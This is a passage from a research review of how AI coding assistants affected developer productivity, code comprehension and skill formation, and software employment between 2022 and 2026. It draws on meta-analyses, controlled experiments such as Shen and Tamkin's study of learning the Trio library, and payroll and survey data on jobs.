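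Maier and colleagues added the studies one at a time in order of publication, and the average effect did not rise as models improved. They suggest that the power of the model may not be what drives productivity. The data are too weak to support this inference, because publication lags behind the tools and the mix of studies may have changed. If later studies more often covered ordinary work, where gains are smaller, that shift could have hidden an improvement in the tools. Six of the 14 studies tested Copilot and two tested Cursor, and none can have included the agents of 2026. Demirer and colleagues applied one method to successive tools and found that the effect of Claude Code on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model in November 2025.

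Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, considered the studies too different to pool. They reviewed 45 papers and reports and found 187 different measures of productivity or something close to it. A typical paper used about five or six. Even measures that sound alike can differ. Some studies timed how long a pull request waited for approval, while others timed how long it waited to be merged, which happens later.

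Of 167 results on productivity, 63% were positive, 10% were negative and the rest were neutral or mixed. Among results based on developers' perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. Survey wording may explain some of this difference. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that nothing changed or that things got worse, and the researcher can't tell which.

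Counting only the direction of each result has its own weakness, because a tiny gain counts as much as a huge one, and some papers contributed several results. Wittig and colleagues call their statistical comparisons exploratory for that reason. Still, the pattern agrees with METR's first trial, in which developers believed AI had saved them time when their work had taken longer with it.

### Inside the AI laboratories

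The companies that make the models also write software, and their accounts of their own work can differ greatly from these studies. They often cite the share of code that AI writes, which is a poor guide to productivity. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, while the number of pull requests per developer roughly doubled. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American developers on GitHub and raised output by 3.6%, so people would otherwise have written most of that code themselves.

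Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey about the use of its models. METR (2026) judged that the answers provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR also knew from its own research that people's answers to such questions tend to be badly calibrated.

METR's assessment of Anthropic that November relied on other evidence, including interviews and internal data on models, staff and computing power. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. The main measurement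 was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that most of the evidence it found most informative had been removed, though much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The part attributed to AI is the least certain, because a laboratory that hires more researchers and buys more computing power would speed up even without its own models.

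In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. On 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement "a major factor" in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here means AI systems helping researchers design, train and debug their successors. Both statements could be true. If progress gets harder every year, AI could be doing a growing share of the work while the overall pace stays the same.

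A laboratory might gain more than an ordinary firm, and the main reason is probably the kind of work it does. A researcher who asks an agent to make a training program run faster can measure the result at once and throw the code away after the experiment. A bank's engineers have to fit each change into old software, get it approved and keep it working for years. Even at a company that was keen on AI, He and colleagues found hardly any gain in old code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR observed no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress from speeding up further, whereas Chen and Stratton found the opposite in code review.

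The results also measure different things. METR estimated how fast models were getting better at tests, while Chen and Stratton counted finished tasks at firms that mostly sell products other than AI models. A laboratory could double its rate of progress by finding a better training method that takes only a few hundred lines of code, and this would barely change an index of pull requests.

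## Whether developers understand the code they accept, 2022–2026

Coding agents let companies merge more code, sometimes with less human review, but a person may still have to repair that code when it fails. People who doubt that developers will be able to do so make three different claims: that developers accept code they don't understand, that they don't learn skills they otherwise would have, and that they lose skills they once had.

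Experiments support the claim that programmers who use AI assistants sometimes understand their code less well and learn less, but there is hardly any evidence that professionals have lost skills. Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to write a function using a library that is new to her. A week later she can't explain the function, although she could work it out in an hour, and she has missed a chance to learn the library. But she may be as good a programmer as before. To show that she has lost a skill, researchers would have to find something she used to do without AI and no longer can.

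### What developers reported in the GPT-4 era

In the 2022 experiments, some participants had trouble debugging an assistant's code or were too confident in it. Developers later described related worries about their own work. Al Haque, LaToza and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development*, surveyed 128 people, most with no more than five years' professional experience, and interviewed 17. In the survey, 119 respondents used AI to learn about new technologies, while 94 worried that learning this way would make them rely on AI too much, 88 that it would leave gaps in their knowledge and 87 that it would weaken their problem-solving.

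The interviewees used the same tools in very different ways. One developer asked ChatGPT for practice problems, solved them and then compared answers. An analyst said AI was like the calculator, which had replaced mental arithmetic, and added, "I just don't think about it on my own anymore." A research engineer said the team's chat channels for help with Python and web development had mostly gone quiet because people would rather ask AI than reveal what they didn't know. A team can lose shared knowledge this way even if every member gets a correct answer.

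These are impressions rather than measurements. Al Haque and colleagues also recruited mainly through their own social media accounts, mailing lists and local contacts. In Liang and colleagues' 2023 survey, few users said they often had trouble understanding the tools' code. That finding is compatible with the later worries, because someone can understand each suggestion and still fear that they aren't learning to work without the tools.

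### Cognitive debt

By 2026 developers were using the term "cognitive debt" for the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it to change or repair it. The term extends an older metaphor, technical debt, which is the extra work that shortcuts in the code cause later. Storey's *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) treats cognitive debt as a team's loss of shared understanding, and adds "intent debt" for missing records of why the software is the way it is.

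Code that nobody understands becomes a debt only if it has to change. Nobody needs to understand a prototype that will soon be thrown away, so it creates no debt. It also isn't a problem if one developer can't explain the payment system, as long as a colleague can.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 sources on the subject, mostly articles by practitioners. A common account is that the code works and passes its tests, so nobody notices that developers don't understand it until someone has to fix or explain something. The writers blamed the speed at which AI produces code, deadline pressure and shallower reviews. One pointed out that when a senior engineer leaves, some of their understanding survives in notes, old messages and colleagues' memories, whereas the reasoning in an AI session disappears when the session ends. Another contrasted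 a ten-minute repair by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when no one does, but the review gives no data for these figures.

Practitioners also proposed remedies. Some would forbid developers to merge a change they can't explain, and one described setting up an agent to quiz the developer and block the commit until the answers are good enough. Others generate only as much code as they can review in one sitting, or write down why they chose an approach. Two sources recommended typing out the AI's code by hand to build understanding, though an experiment earlier that year had given some reason to doubt that this works.

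The review is a useful catalogue of concerns, but it can't show how common they are. Tavantzis and colleagues searched for phrases such as "cognitive debt" and "lack of understanding", which mostly finds people who already see a problem, and they chose not to count how often each theme came up. The sources are also not fully independent, because many responded to a February 2026 post by Storey, who co-wrote the review. The team did leave out sources that merely restated her position.

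### An experiment on learning a new library

In the best-known experiment on learning, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio. Trio is a Python library for asynchronous programming, which lets a program do other work while it waits for something such as a server's reply. Half the programmers could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that had access to their code and could write a full solution on request. Everyone could search the web.

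Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and code that retrieved records and handled errors caused by missing ones. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. It covered the concepts behind Trio, reading code and finding faults, but not writing code. Participants knew about the quiz in advance, but the instructions also told them to finish the tasks as fast as possible.

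The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, which employs Tamkin and funded the work through its fellowship programme. Both the paper and Anthropic's summary describe the AI group's score as "17%" lower, but the difference is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score.

The 17-percentage-point difference is slightly uncertain. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is 15 percentage points, and the chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 65% for the group without AI. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.010), but each group had only 26 people, and the reported figures imply a confidence interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points.

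The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average and the group without AI in about 25, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The design may have reduced AI's advantage. In a 20-person pilot, the AI group was significantly faster, partly because people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin wanted to study Trio rather than syntax, so they added syntax hints for the main experiment. Even then, 4 of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

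Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for at least seven years and only four for less than four years, although Anthropic calls the group "mostly junior". They were all new to Trio. Those who worked without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI made more errors and had to fix them. The median participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some were typing slips, but participants could learn about Trio from others. For example, Python warns when code starts an asynchronous operation but never waits for its result, and the quiz tested that idea. The explanation is plausible, though the researchers had not planned the breakdown by question type.

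### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had AI repeatedly debug or check the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
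| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for concepts or explanations averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. The 12 who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged 33%. The overall average of 50% describes few of the AI users well, because about half seem to have learned as much as people without AI and the rest learned far less.

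Participants chose their own pattern, and the more curious or able ones may have chosen to ask about concepts and would have done well anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is based on only two people. Anthropic says the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores, so it does not establish that anyone can use AI safely by asking for explanations.

A trial in school mathematics provides better evidence that the type of help matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes the trial, which other researchers ran with about a thousand high-school students. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor later scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than students who had practised without it. Those whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions showed no detectable loss. The researchers assigned the kind of help at random, so the students'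 preferences can't explain the result. It is unknown whether the result carries over to professional programmers.

### Objections to the experiment

The software engineer Sean Goedecke objected mainly to the finding on speed. In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, he noted that about half of the AI group had retyped some or all of the assistant's code instead of pasting it. He calculated that the remaining AI users were 25% faster. This is a fair warning against using the experiment to argue that AI saves no time. But excluding people because of how they worked undoes the random assignment, since those who pasted may have been faster workers to begin with.

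People who retyped the code scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so retyping does not explain the low scores. This result also casts doubt on the advice of practitioners who recommend retyping as a way to learn. However, only nine people retyped everything, and retyping may work better with a colleague there to discuss the code.

Goedecke also questioned the choice of GPT-4o, by then an old model. A newer model might have saved more time, but GPT-4o could already solve both tasks completely and correctly, so its mistakes are unlikely to be the main reason people learned less. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they require less of the user.

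He argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if they do more tasks. If AI users learn 75% as much per task, which is roughly the ratio of the quiz scores, they have to complete a third more tasks in the same time to learn as much overall. In this experiment, they worked only about 9% faster. The four who had AI write everything were about 28% faster than the group without AI but scored only 58% as high. On these figures, the extra speed doesn't make up for the lost learning, though it could with an agent that made someone three times as fast. The calculation is only a rough guide because it treats quiz scores as amounts learned and assumes that every new task teaches as much as the last.

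Another objection is that a quiz a few minutes after the task shows little about lasting knowledge. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) partly addresses this with an experiment in which 55 students took a quiz about their work at the end of the session and again 48 hours later. Students with AI wrote better code, scoring 0.89 out of 1 against 0.69, but remembered less of it, by the same margin in both quizzes. Twelve of the 29 AI users could not recall a single line of their own program, compared with one of the 26 others. Two days is still a short time, and recalling a line of code is a narrow test of knowledge.

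The use of an unfamiliar library also limits the result. Participants received a flat fee of $150 and had no reason to remember Trio afterwards, whereas an engineer who needed it at work would keep using it and learn from later tasks. The experiment shows that AI can slow the first hour of learning, but it didn't measure how the two groups would compare after six months of using Trio every day.

### Finding errors in one's own code

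*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) tested whether people understood the code they had just produced, whereas Shen and Tamkin tested knowledge of a library. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew some Java. Each wrote one short program alone, wrote another with an AI chat tool, and only read the description of a third. One task was to calculate invoices for different types of customer.

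The researchers then planted errors in the finished programs, such as reversing a condition or adding one to a number, and asked participants to find them without AI. Each participant searched both of their own programs and a ready-made solution to the third task. Participants had not known about this test beforehand, so they had no special reason to study their code.

| Code | Errors found | Average time searching | Estimated time per error found |
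|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

Participants took 20% less time to search code they had written themselves than code they had produced with AI, and they found 11% more errors in it (3.5 of the four in each program, compared with 3.2). After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, the estimated time per error found was about 22% lower for self-written code, a difference that is only just statistically significant (interval about 1% to 38%, p = 0.043). Participants did much better on code they had produced with AI than on code they had never seen, so they had learned something about it from prompting and checking.

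Writing the program took 24 minutes 41 seconds on average without AI and 14 minutes 31 seconds with it. With AI, developers spent about ten minutes less writing but half a minute more searching, and they missed a third of an error more on average. Many developers would accept that trade for a program this small. The balance could be different in a large system, where a missed error may cause days of extra work, but the experiment did not test one.

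The test also gave self-written code an advantage it often lacks in real debugging, because people can spot a planted error by remembering what the line used to say. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code this way, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. A real mistake has usually been there from the start, and the person who made it may still believe the line is right. Memory also fades, so the difference could be smaller after a month. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured recall as well as understanding.

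Participants seemed partly aware of the difference. Before the search, 12 of 33 rated their understanding of the self-written code higher, 3 rated the AI-assisted code higher and 18 rated both the same. Higher ratings were associated with faster searches. Ten said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done". As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who relied most on AI did worst. Those who copied more of the task description into their prompts and kept more of the generated code took longer to find errors. Participants in both studies chose how to work, however, so heavier reliance on AI may not have caused the worse results.

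Both experiments used chat assistants. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents. As Oertel and colleagues describe the study, 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot, and the agent users scored substantially lower on questions about what their own code contained and what it was for. Agents helped with the original task but did not prepare students to extend the program without one. The students knew they understood less but preferred agents because agents were quick and easy. This supports Shen and Tamkin's expectation that the loss of understanding would be greater with agents, at least for students.

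### Studies that found no loss

Other experiments found no clear effect on understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) asked 15 graduate students to add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines. With Copilot, students finished the first part of the work in half the time, and their code passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests, compared with 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on questions about the application with Copilot and 52% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.59).

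The experiment is too small to rule out a loss of understanding, and the order of the tasks may have hidden one. Everyone worked without Copilot first, so they already knew the application when they began to use the tool. That familiarity should have raised their later scores, but it didn't. The results do show that working code is a poor sign of understanding. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 on the questions. Students who scored above the median went back 4.7 times as often as the rest to inspect code they had just written or inserted. Qiao and colleagues can't tell whether this habit improved the students' understanding or whether better programmers already have it.

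White, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, gave 20 students short pieces of Java to read, some with a chatbot's help and some without. Quiz scores were high either way, with no sign that the chatbot improved them. But the questions were too easy to show much benefit, and reading someone else's code is different from having AI write it.

The students also wore a small motor that vibrated every few seconds, and pressed a button when they felt it. Slower reactions suggest that the main task is taking more attention. Reactions were 11% slower with the chatbot, even after White and colleagues excluded periods of typing, yet students did not report working harder. Asking developers whether AI makes code easier to read may therefore miss some of the effort.

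Tools can also be designed to help people understand the code they produce. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment with Ivie, a tool that displays short explanations next to newly generated code. Programmers using Ivie answered 90% of comprehension questions correctly, compared with 65% for those using an ordinary chatbot in the editor. This suggests that some of the loss of understanding comes from how assistants present code and could be avoided. Both groups used AI, so the experiment does not show that Ivie users understood the code better than if they had written it themselves.

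The broadest evidence on learning comes from a meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues, which also covered productivity. It combined 11 estimates from 10 studies, with 1,069 school and university students in total. On average, students who had learned programming with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher in exams, but the interval, from −0.18 to 0.47, is too wide to show a benefit or a harm.

The average combines two kinds of exam. When students could use AI in the exam, those in the AI group scored 0.76 standard deviations higher, which would put the average student with AI ahead of about 78% of the others. When they could not, the difference was −0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24. The first result shows what students can do with the tool but is weak evidence of what they have learned. The second is the relevant test of learning, and it suggests that AI neither helped nor harmed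 much on average, though a moderate loss remains possible.

Shen and Tamkin found a loss of 0.74 standard deviations, far outside that interval. But the interval is for the average of many studies, whose individual results varied widely. Most of the courses lasted weeks, so students could also learn from teachers and from exercises they did without AI, while Shen and Tamkin's participants had a single session. Students in some courses may also have had more guidance on using the tools.

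AI can also improve learning. Fan describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on later tests taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant for explanations. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains when they had to work without it. Fan covers learning in general, not just programming, and concludes that the studies don't show whether AI is reducing skills across the population.

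### Whether professionals have lost skills

Shen and Tamkin measured how much people learned about Trio. None of the participants had used it before, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. Many writers still treat the result as evidence that developers' skills are decaying. *Agents That Teach* (2026), for instance, defines skill atrophy as the gradual deterioration of abilities that people don't practise, and cites the lower quiz scores as early evidence of it. Shen and Tamkin invite the confusion by writing of an "erosion" of skills.

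There is almost no direct evidence of lasting skill loss among software engineers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) finds only self-reports and industry data such as GitClear's, which counted changes to code and did not test anyone's ability. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) follows professional engineers over time, which it reports few studies had done, but it examines how they perceive their work, not what they can do without AI. Borg and colleagues warned of deskilling, but their experiment did not measure it.

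*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) uses records of how elite programmers practise and finds a change in practice style consistent with the use of AI. The change comes from differences between cohorts of users, not from established users changing their habits. It may therefore be evidence about how newcomers learn, but it doesn't show that experienced programmers got worse.

The most discussed evidence from any profession on whether using AI erodes skill comes from medicine. After clinics introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies, experienced doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists serious objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection rates, and the number of growths found per examination did not fall significantly.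 Even if the decline was real, spotting a growth on a screen in real time is very different from working out why a program fails.

A convincing study would test the same engineers without AI before they adopted it and again a year or two later, alongside similar engineers who had used it less. Such a study is now hard to arrange because most developers have already started using AI, and METR found in its second trial that many refuse to work without it. Their refusal isn't evidence of lost skill, since people also avoid slow methods they still know how to use.

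Goedecke thinks engineers who use agents are bound to learn less about their code, but that avoiding agents would make them worse at their jobs, because they are paid to deliver software. He suggests they may eventually have to set aside perhaps 20% of their time to study the code by hand, much as doctors take courses to keep up their knowledge. An employer that counted only merged pull requests would see that time as lost output. Junior developers may suffer most if employers don't allow time for study, because they have fewer skills to fall back on when the AI is wrong.

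## Jobs, hiring and the division of work, 2022–2026

In early 2026 the United States had more software developers than when ChatGPT appeared, but programming jobs were growing much more slowly than before, and employment among the youngest developers had fallen. AI may have caused some of this. It is hard to say how much, because in 2022 interest rates also rose, technology companies ended a hiring boom, and a US tax change made software development more expensive in the short run.

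### What exposure estimates measure

Forecasters in 2023 had almost no data on how AI was affecting jobs, so they started from lists of what workers do, as Hatzius and colleagues did in their forecast for Goldman Sachs. Eloundou and colleagues, whose ratings later studies have used most, estimated each occupation's exposure, the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. According to Crane and Soto's *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Eloundou's team had GPT-4 rate the activities listed for each occupation in O*NET, a US government database, and confirmed that GPT-4's ratings largely agreed with those of human raters.

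An exposure score measures the share of a job's tasks that AI can speed up. It does not predict job losses. If AI can speed up six of a developer's ten tasks, the developer's exposure is 60% whether or not the employer has bought an AI tool, and whether the tool saves ten minutes a day or three hours. The score also does not indicate whether the employer will use the saved time to cut staff or to build more software.

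The ratings were also made early, and GPT-4 had little information about the tools it was assessing because its training data ended in September 2021. Crane and Soto compared the ratings with data on what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do. Each measure put roughly a fifth of American employment in its most exposed group, but only about half of the jobs in one group were also in the other. Programming was an exception, with more than 98% of coding jobs in the most exposed group on both measures.

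If AI is changing employment anywhere, programmers should be among the first to notice. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) choose the profession as a test case for the same reason in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*. But task lists can mislead even for this profession. O*NET's list for software developers mentions designing software and meeting clients, and makes it seem that they do only a little coding. Crane and Soto set aside the resulting low score because developers surveyed about their duties said they did a great deal of coding.

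### Why higher productivity can raise or lower employment

*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes two opposing effects. AI can replace workers whose tasks it automates, but it can also make workers more productive and so increase demand for labour. For programmers, the balance depends largely on how much more software customers buy when its price falls. Economists call this the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the amount customers buy by about 0.5%.

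Suppose AI raises output per developer by 26%, the increase in pull requests that Cui and colleagues estimated. The same software then takes 1/1.26 as much labour, or about 21% less. If its price falls by the same proportion, customers buy 1.26^*e* times as much, where *e* is the price elasticity of demand, written as a positive number. The number of developers needed changes by a factor of 1.26^*e* ÷ 1.26, or 1.26^(*e* − 1).

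| Price elasticity (*e*) | Change in software sold | Change in developers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
| 1 | +26% | none |
| 1.5 | +41% | +12% |

The calculation assumes that developers' pay is the only cost of making software, that this pay stays the same, and that competition forces companies to pass on the whole saving. It also treats 26% more pull requests as 26% more software, which is doubtful because Chen and Stratton found much smaller increases in finished work than in code. If output per developer rises by only 8%, employment falls by about 4% with the elasticity of 0.5 and rises by about 4% with the elasticity of 1.5.

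Prices may not fall in line with productivity gains either. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to raise their productivity over the next three years and to have a moderately negative effect on employment, but they did not expect a significant fall in their selling prices. The survey covered many kinds of firms, so it is only weak evidence about software. If software prices and sales stayed the same, companies would need 21% fewer developers. If prices fell by 10%, they would need 7% fewer even with a price elasticity of demand of 1.5.

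Demand can also grow without a price cut, because more productive developers can make better products or new ones. The economist James Bessen thinks this has been happening for decades. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (2026), he reports that American software output per developer rose by 150% between 2003 and 2025, as programmers gained automated testing, cloud computing and other tools. Total output grew even faster, so the number of developers rose. Output per developer grew by 3.9% a year until 2022 and by 6% a year after that. Bessen calls the faster growth only suggestive evidence of an effect from AI, because the period is so short.

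He finds it hard to see why a further gain of 50% would not increase jobs as well. But the 150% gain took 22 years, an average of about 4% a year. A 50% gain over three years would be more than 14% a year, and demand would have to grow at least that fast to prevent job losses. Crane and Soto think demand is more likely to respond this way in the long run than in the short run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

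Bessen also points out that demand can run out. In the 19th century, machines greatly reduced the labour needed to make cloth, yet textile employment grew for decades because lower prices attracted so many new buyers. By the mid-20th century people already had plenty of clothes, and further price cuts no longer created many jobs.

Technology can also have a large effect on an occupation even when the number of jobs stays steady. US banks employed about as many tellers after cash machines spread as before, partly because branches became cheaper, so banks opened more. But Crane and Soto show that the number of tellers would have grown dramatically if tellers had kept their share of the banking workforce.

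### How developers divided their time

AI can change the tasks in a job without changing how many people do it. Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* among maintainers of open-source projects, who look after the code and decide which changes to accept. From June 2022, GitHub gave maintainers of popular projects free access to Copilot, selecting the projects with a secret ranking formula and a cut-off.

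The researchers, two of whom worked at GitHub and Microsoft, compared developers just above and just below the cut-off. Nobody outside GitHub knew the formula, so developers could not easily push their projects past it, and the two groups should have been similar. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it can give good evidence of cause and effect as long as nothing else changes at the cut-off.

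Among developers who qualified for free access, the share of activity spent on coding rose by 5.4 percentage points, or 12%, over two years. The share spent on project management, such as handling bug reports and reviewing other people's changes, fell by 10 points, or 25%. These developers worked in projects with 17 fewer other people, compared with a baseline of 22, and tried 22% more programming languages. The shift towards coding was larger among those who were newer to GitHub or had fewer followers.

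These are shares of actions recorded on GitHub, not of hours worked, so a developer who saves the same code in smaller steps raises the share of coding without spending more time on it. Hoffmann and colleagues also had no data on private projects, where they estimate about half of these developers' activity took place.

The effect on project management also looks too large to come from Copilot use alone. Only about 16% of the developers who qualified ever used the tool in the first year, when the measured effects were strongest. Project management made up about 40% of activity among those who did not qualify. Even if every Copilot user had stopped doing project management, the average share would have fallen by only about 6 points. Something else probably differed at the cut-off, so the study is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

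*The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development*, which also used GitHub's data on Copilot, found that the time spent on coordination rose by 8% across projects as a whole. Code contributions rose by 5.9%, because more developers took part and each contributed slightly more. The two results can both be right, because someone who codes more and discusses less may still leave other people with more changes to discuss and combine.

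### Software jobs, vacancies and pay

Bessen counts 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, a record and over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT was released. Some of that growth may reflect a change in job titles, since the title "computer programmer" has been declining for decades while "software developer" has spread.

Crane and Soto, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used a wider group that includes both titles, as well as web developers, database administrators and some scientists who program. About 5.7 million people held these jobs in November 2022. The economists took their data from a monthly government survey of households and adjusted it to match official employment totals. Employment in the group grew by about 4.9% a year from 2015 until ChatGPT's release, and by about 1% a year afterwards. It stopped growing in the industries where coders are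 most concentrated.

France's statistics office, INSEE (2026), reports that employment in the computer programming industry had fallen over the previous two years in both France and the United States, although the value the industry produced was rising. These figures cover an industry rather than an occupation, so they include a software company's accountants and leave out a bank's programmers. More than half of American coders work outside the industries where they are most concentrated.

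ADP Research, part of a large payroll company, reported that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, whereas the household survey showed growth. Payroll companies gain and lose clients, which can distort their employment totals. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in one sample of ADP's clients fell by 3.7% while official payroll employment rose by 3.1%. ADP's records are more useful for following the same companies over time than for measuring total employment.

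Job postings fell much further than employment. Postings for software developers on the hiring site Indeed dropped by more than half over 2022 and 2023, according to Crane and Soto. Postings stayed mostly flat from 2024 and had begun to edge up by March 2026. Companies can advertise fewer vacancies and still grow if few people leave, but newcomers then have more trouble finding a job.

Newcomers seem to have suffered most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), economists at Stanford, examined payroll records from ADP. According to a summary by Sivan, they found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between October 2022 and July 2025. Employment of more experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI remained stable or grew.

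The trend in coders' average wages did not clearly change in 2022. This is weak evidence that demand for coders did not fall, because the mix of workers has changed. Suppose a team has a junior developer on $80,000 and a senior one on $160,000. If the junior leaves and the company does not hire a replacement, average pay rises from $120,000 to $160,000 without anyone getting a raise.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors later found that base pay had risen somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones after ChatGPT's release, though the difference had since narrowed. The faster rise may only reflect companies hiring fewer of the lower-paid beginners. Base pay leaves out bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income.

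### Young workers in all exposed occupations

The best-known figure on AI and young workers covers many occupations besides programming. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, with payroll records up to June 2026 for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They followed a fixed set of companies and sorted occupations into five groups using Eloundou and colleagues' ratings.

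From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers at the start, there were about 89 at the end in the more exposed jobs and 110 in the less exposed ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this a 19% gap because 89 is 19% below 110, not because 19% of young workers lost their jobs. They found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

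On the study's current measure, the gap widened by four percentage points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version, in 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, but that figure was calculated differently and is not directly comparable.

The gap came mostly from hiring. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. An age group can shrink quickly without layoffs because its members soon age out of it. Almost nobody aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 was still in that age range by June 2026, so companies had to keep hiring young workers just to maintain the group's size.

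If AI is responsible, young people's employment should have fallen most in occupations where AI does the work for them. Using Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude, the economists separated occupations where people mostly delegate tasks to AI from those where they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. Young people's employment fell in occupations with more delegation, but there was no such pattern for use of AI to learn or improve work. This fits an effect of AI better than a general slump in office jobs, although the classification only covers Claude users.

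Education makes the result less certain. In a sample of companies that goes back to 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the difference to 9 points, which was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. If schooling during the pandemic left graduates less prepared, the smaller figure is the better estimate. But AI may be most useful for the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

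The gap from 2022 to 2024 was also much smaller in a large national government survey, at 2 points with an interval that included zero, than in ADP's records, where it was 13 points. The two figures were close for professional, information and financial services, at 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey, and differed most for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore warn against applying their figure to the whole economy.

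### Companies that adopted AI

The ratings show which jobs AI could affect, but not which employers use it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements from more than 280,000 American companies to compare employers. They counted a company as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 3.7% of the companies had done so by March 2025, but these were large and employed 16% of the workers.

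Junior employment had followed the same path at adopters and other companies since 2015. From early 2023 it fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other companies. As in the payroll data, the fall came mainly from slower hiring. Senior employment continued to grow. These results cover all junior jobs, not just programming.

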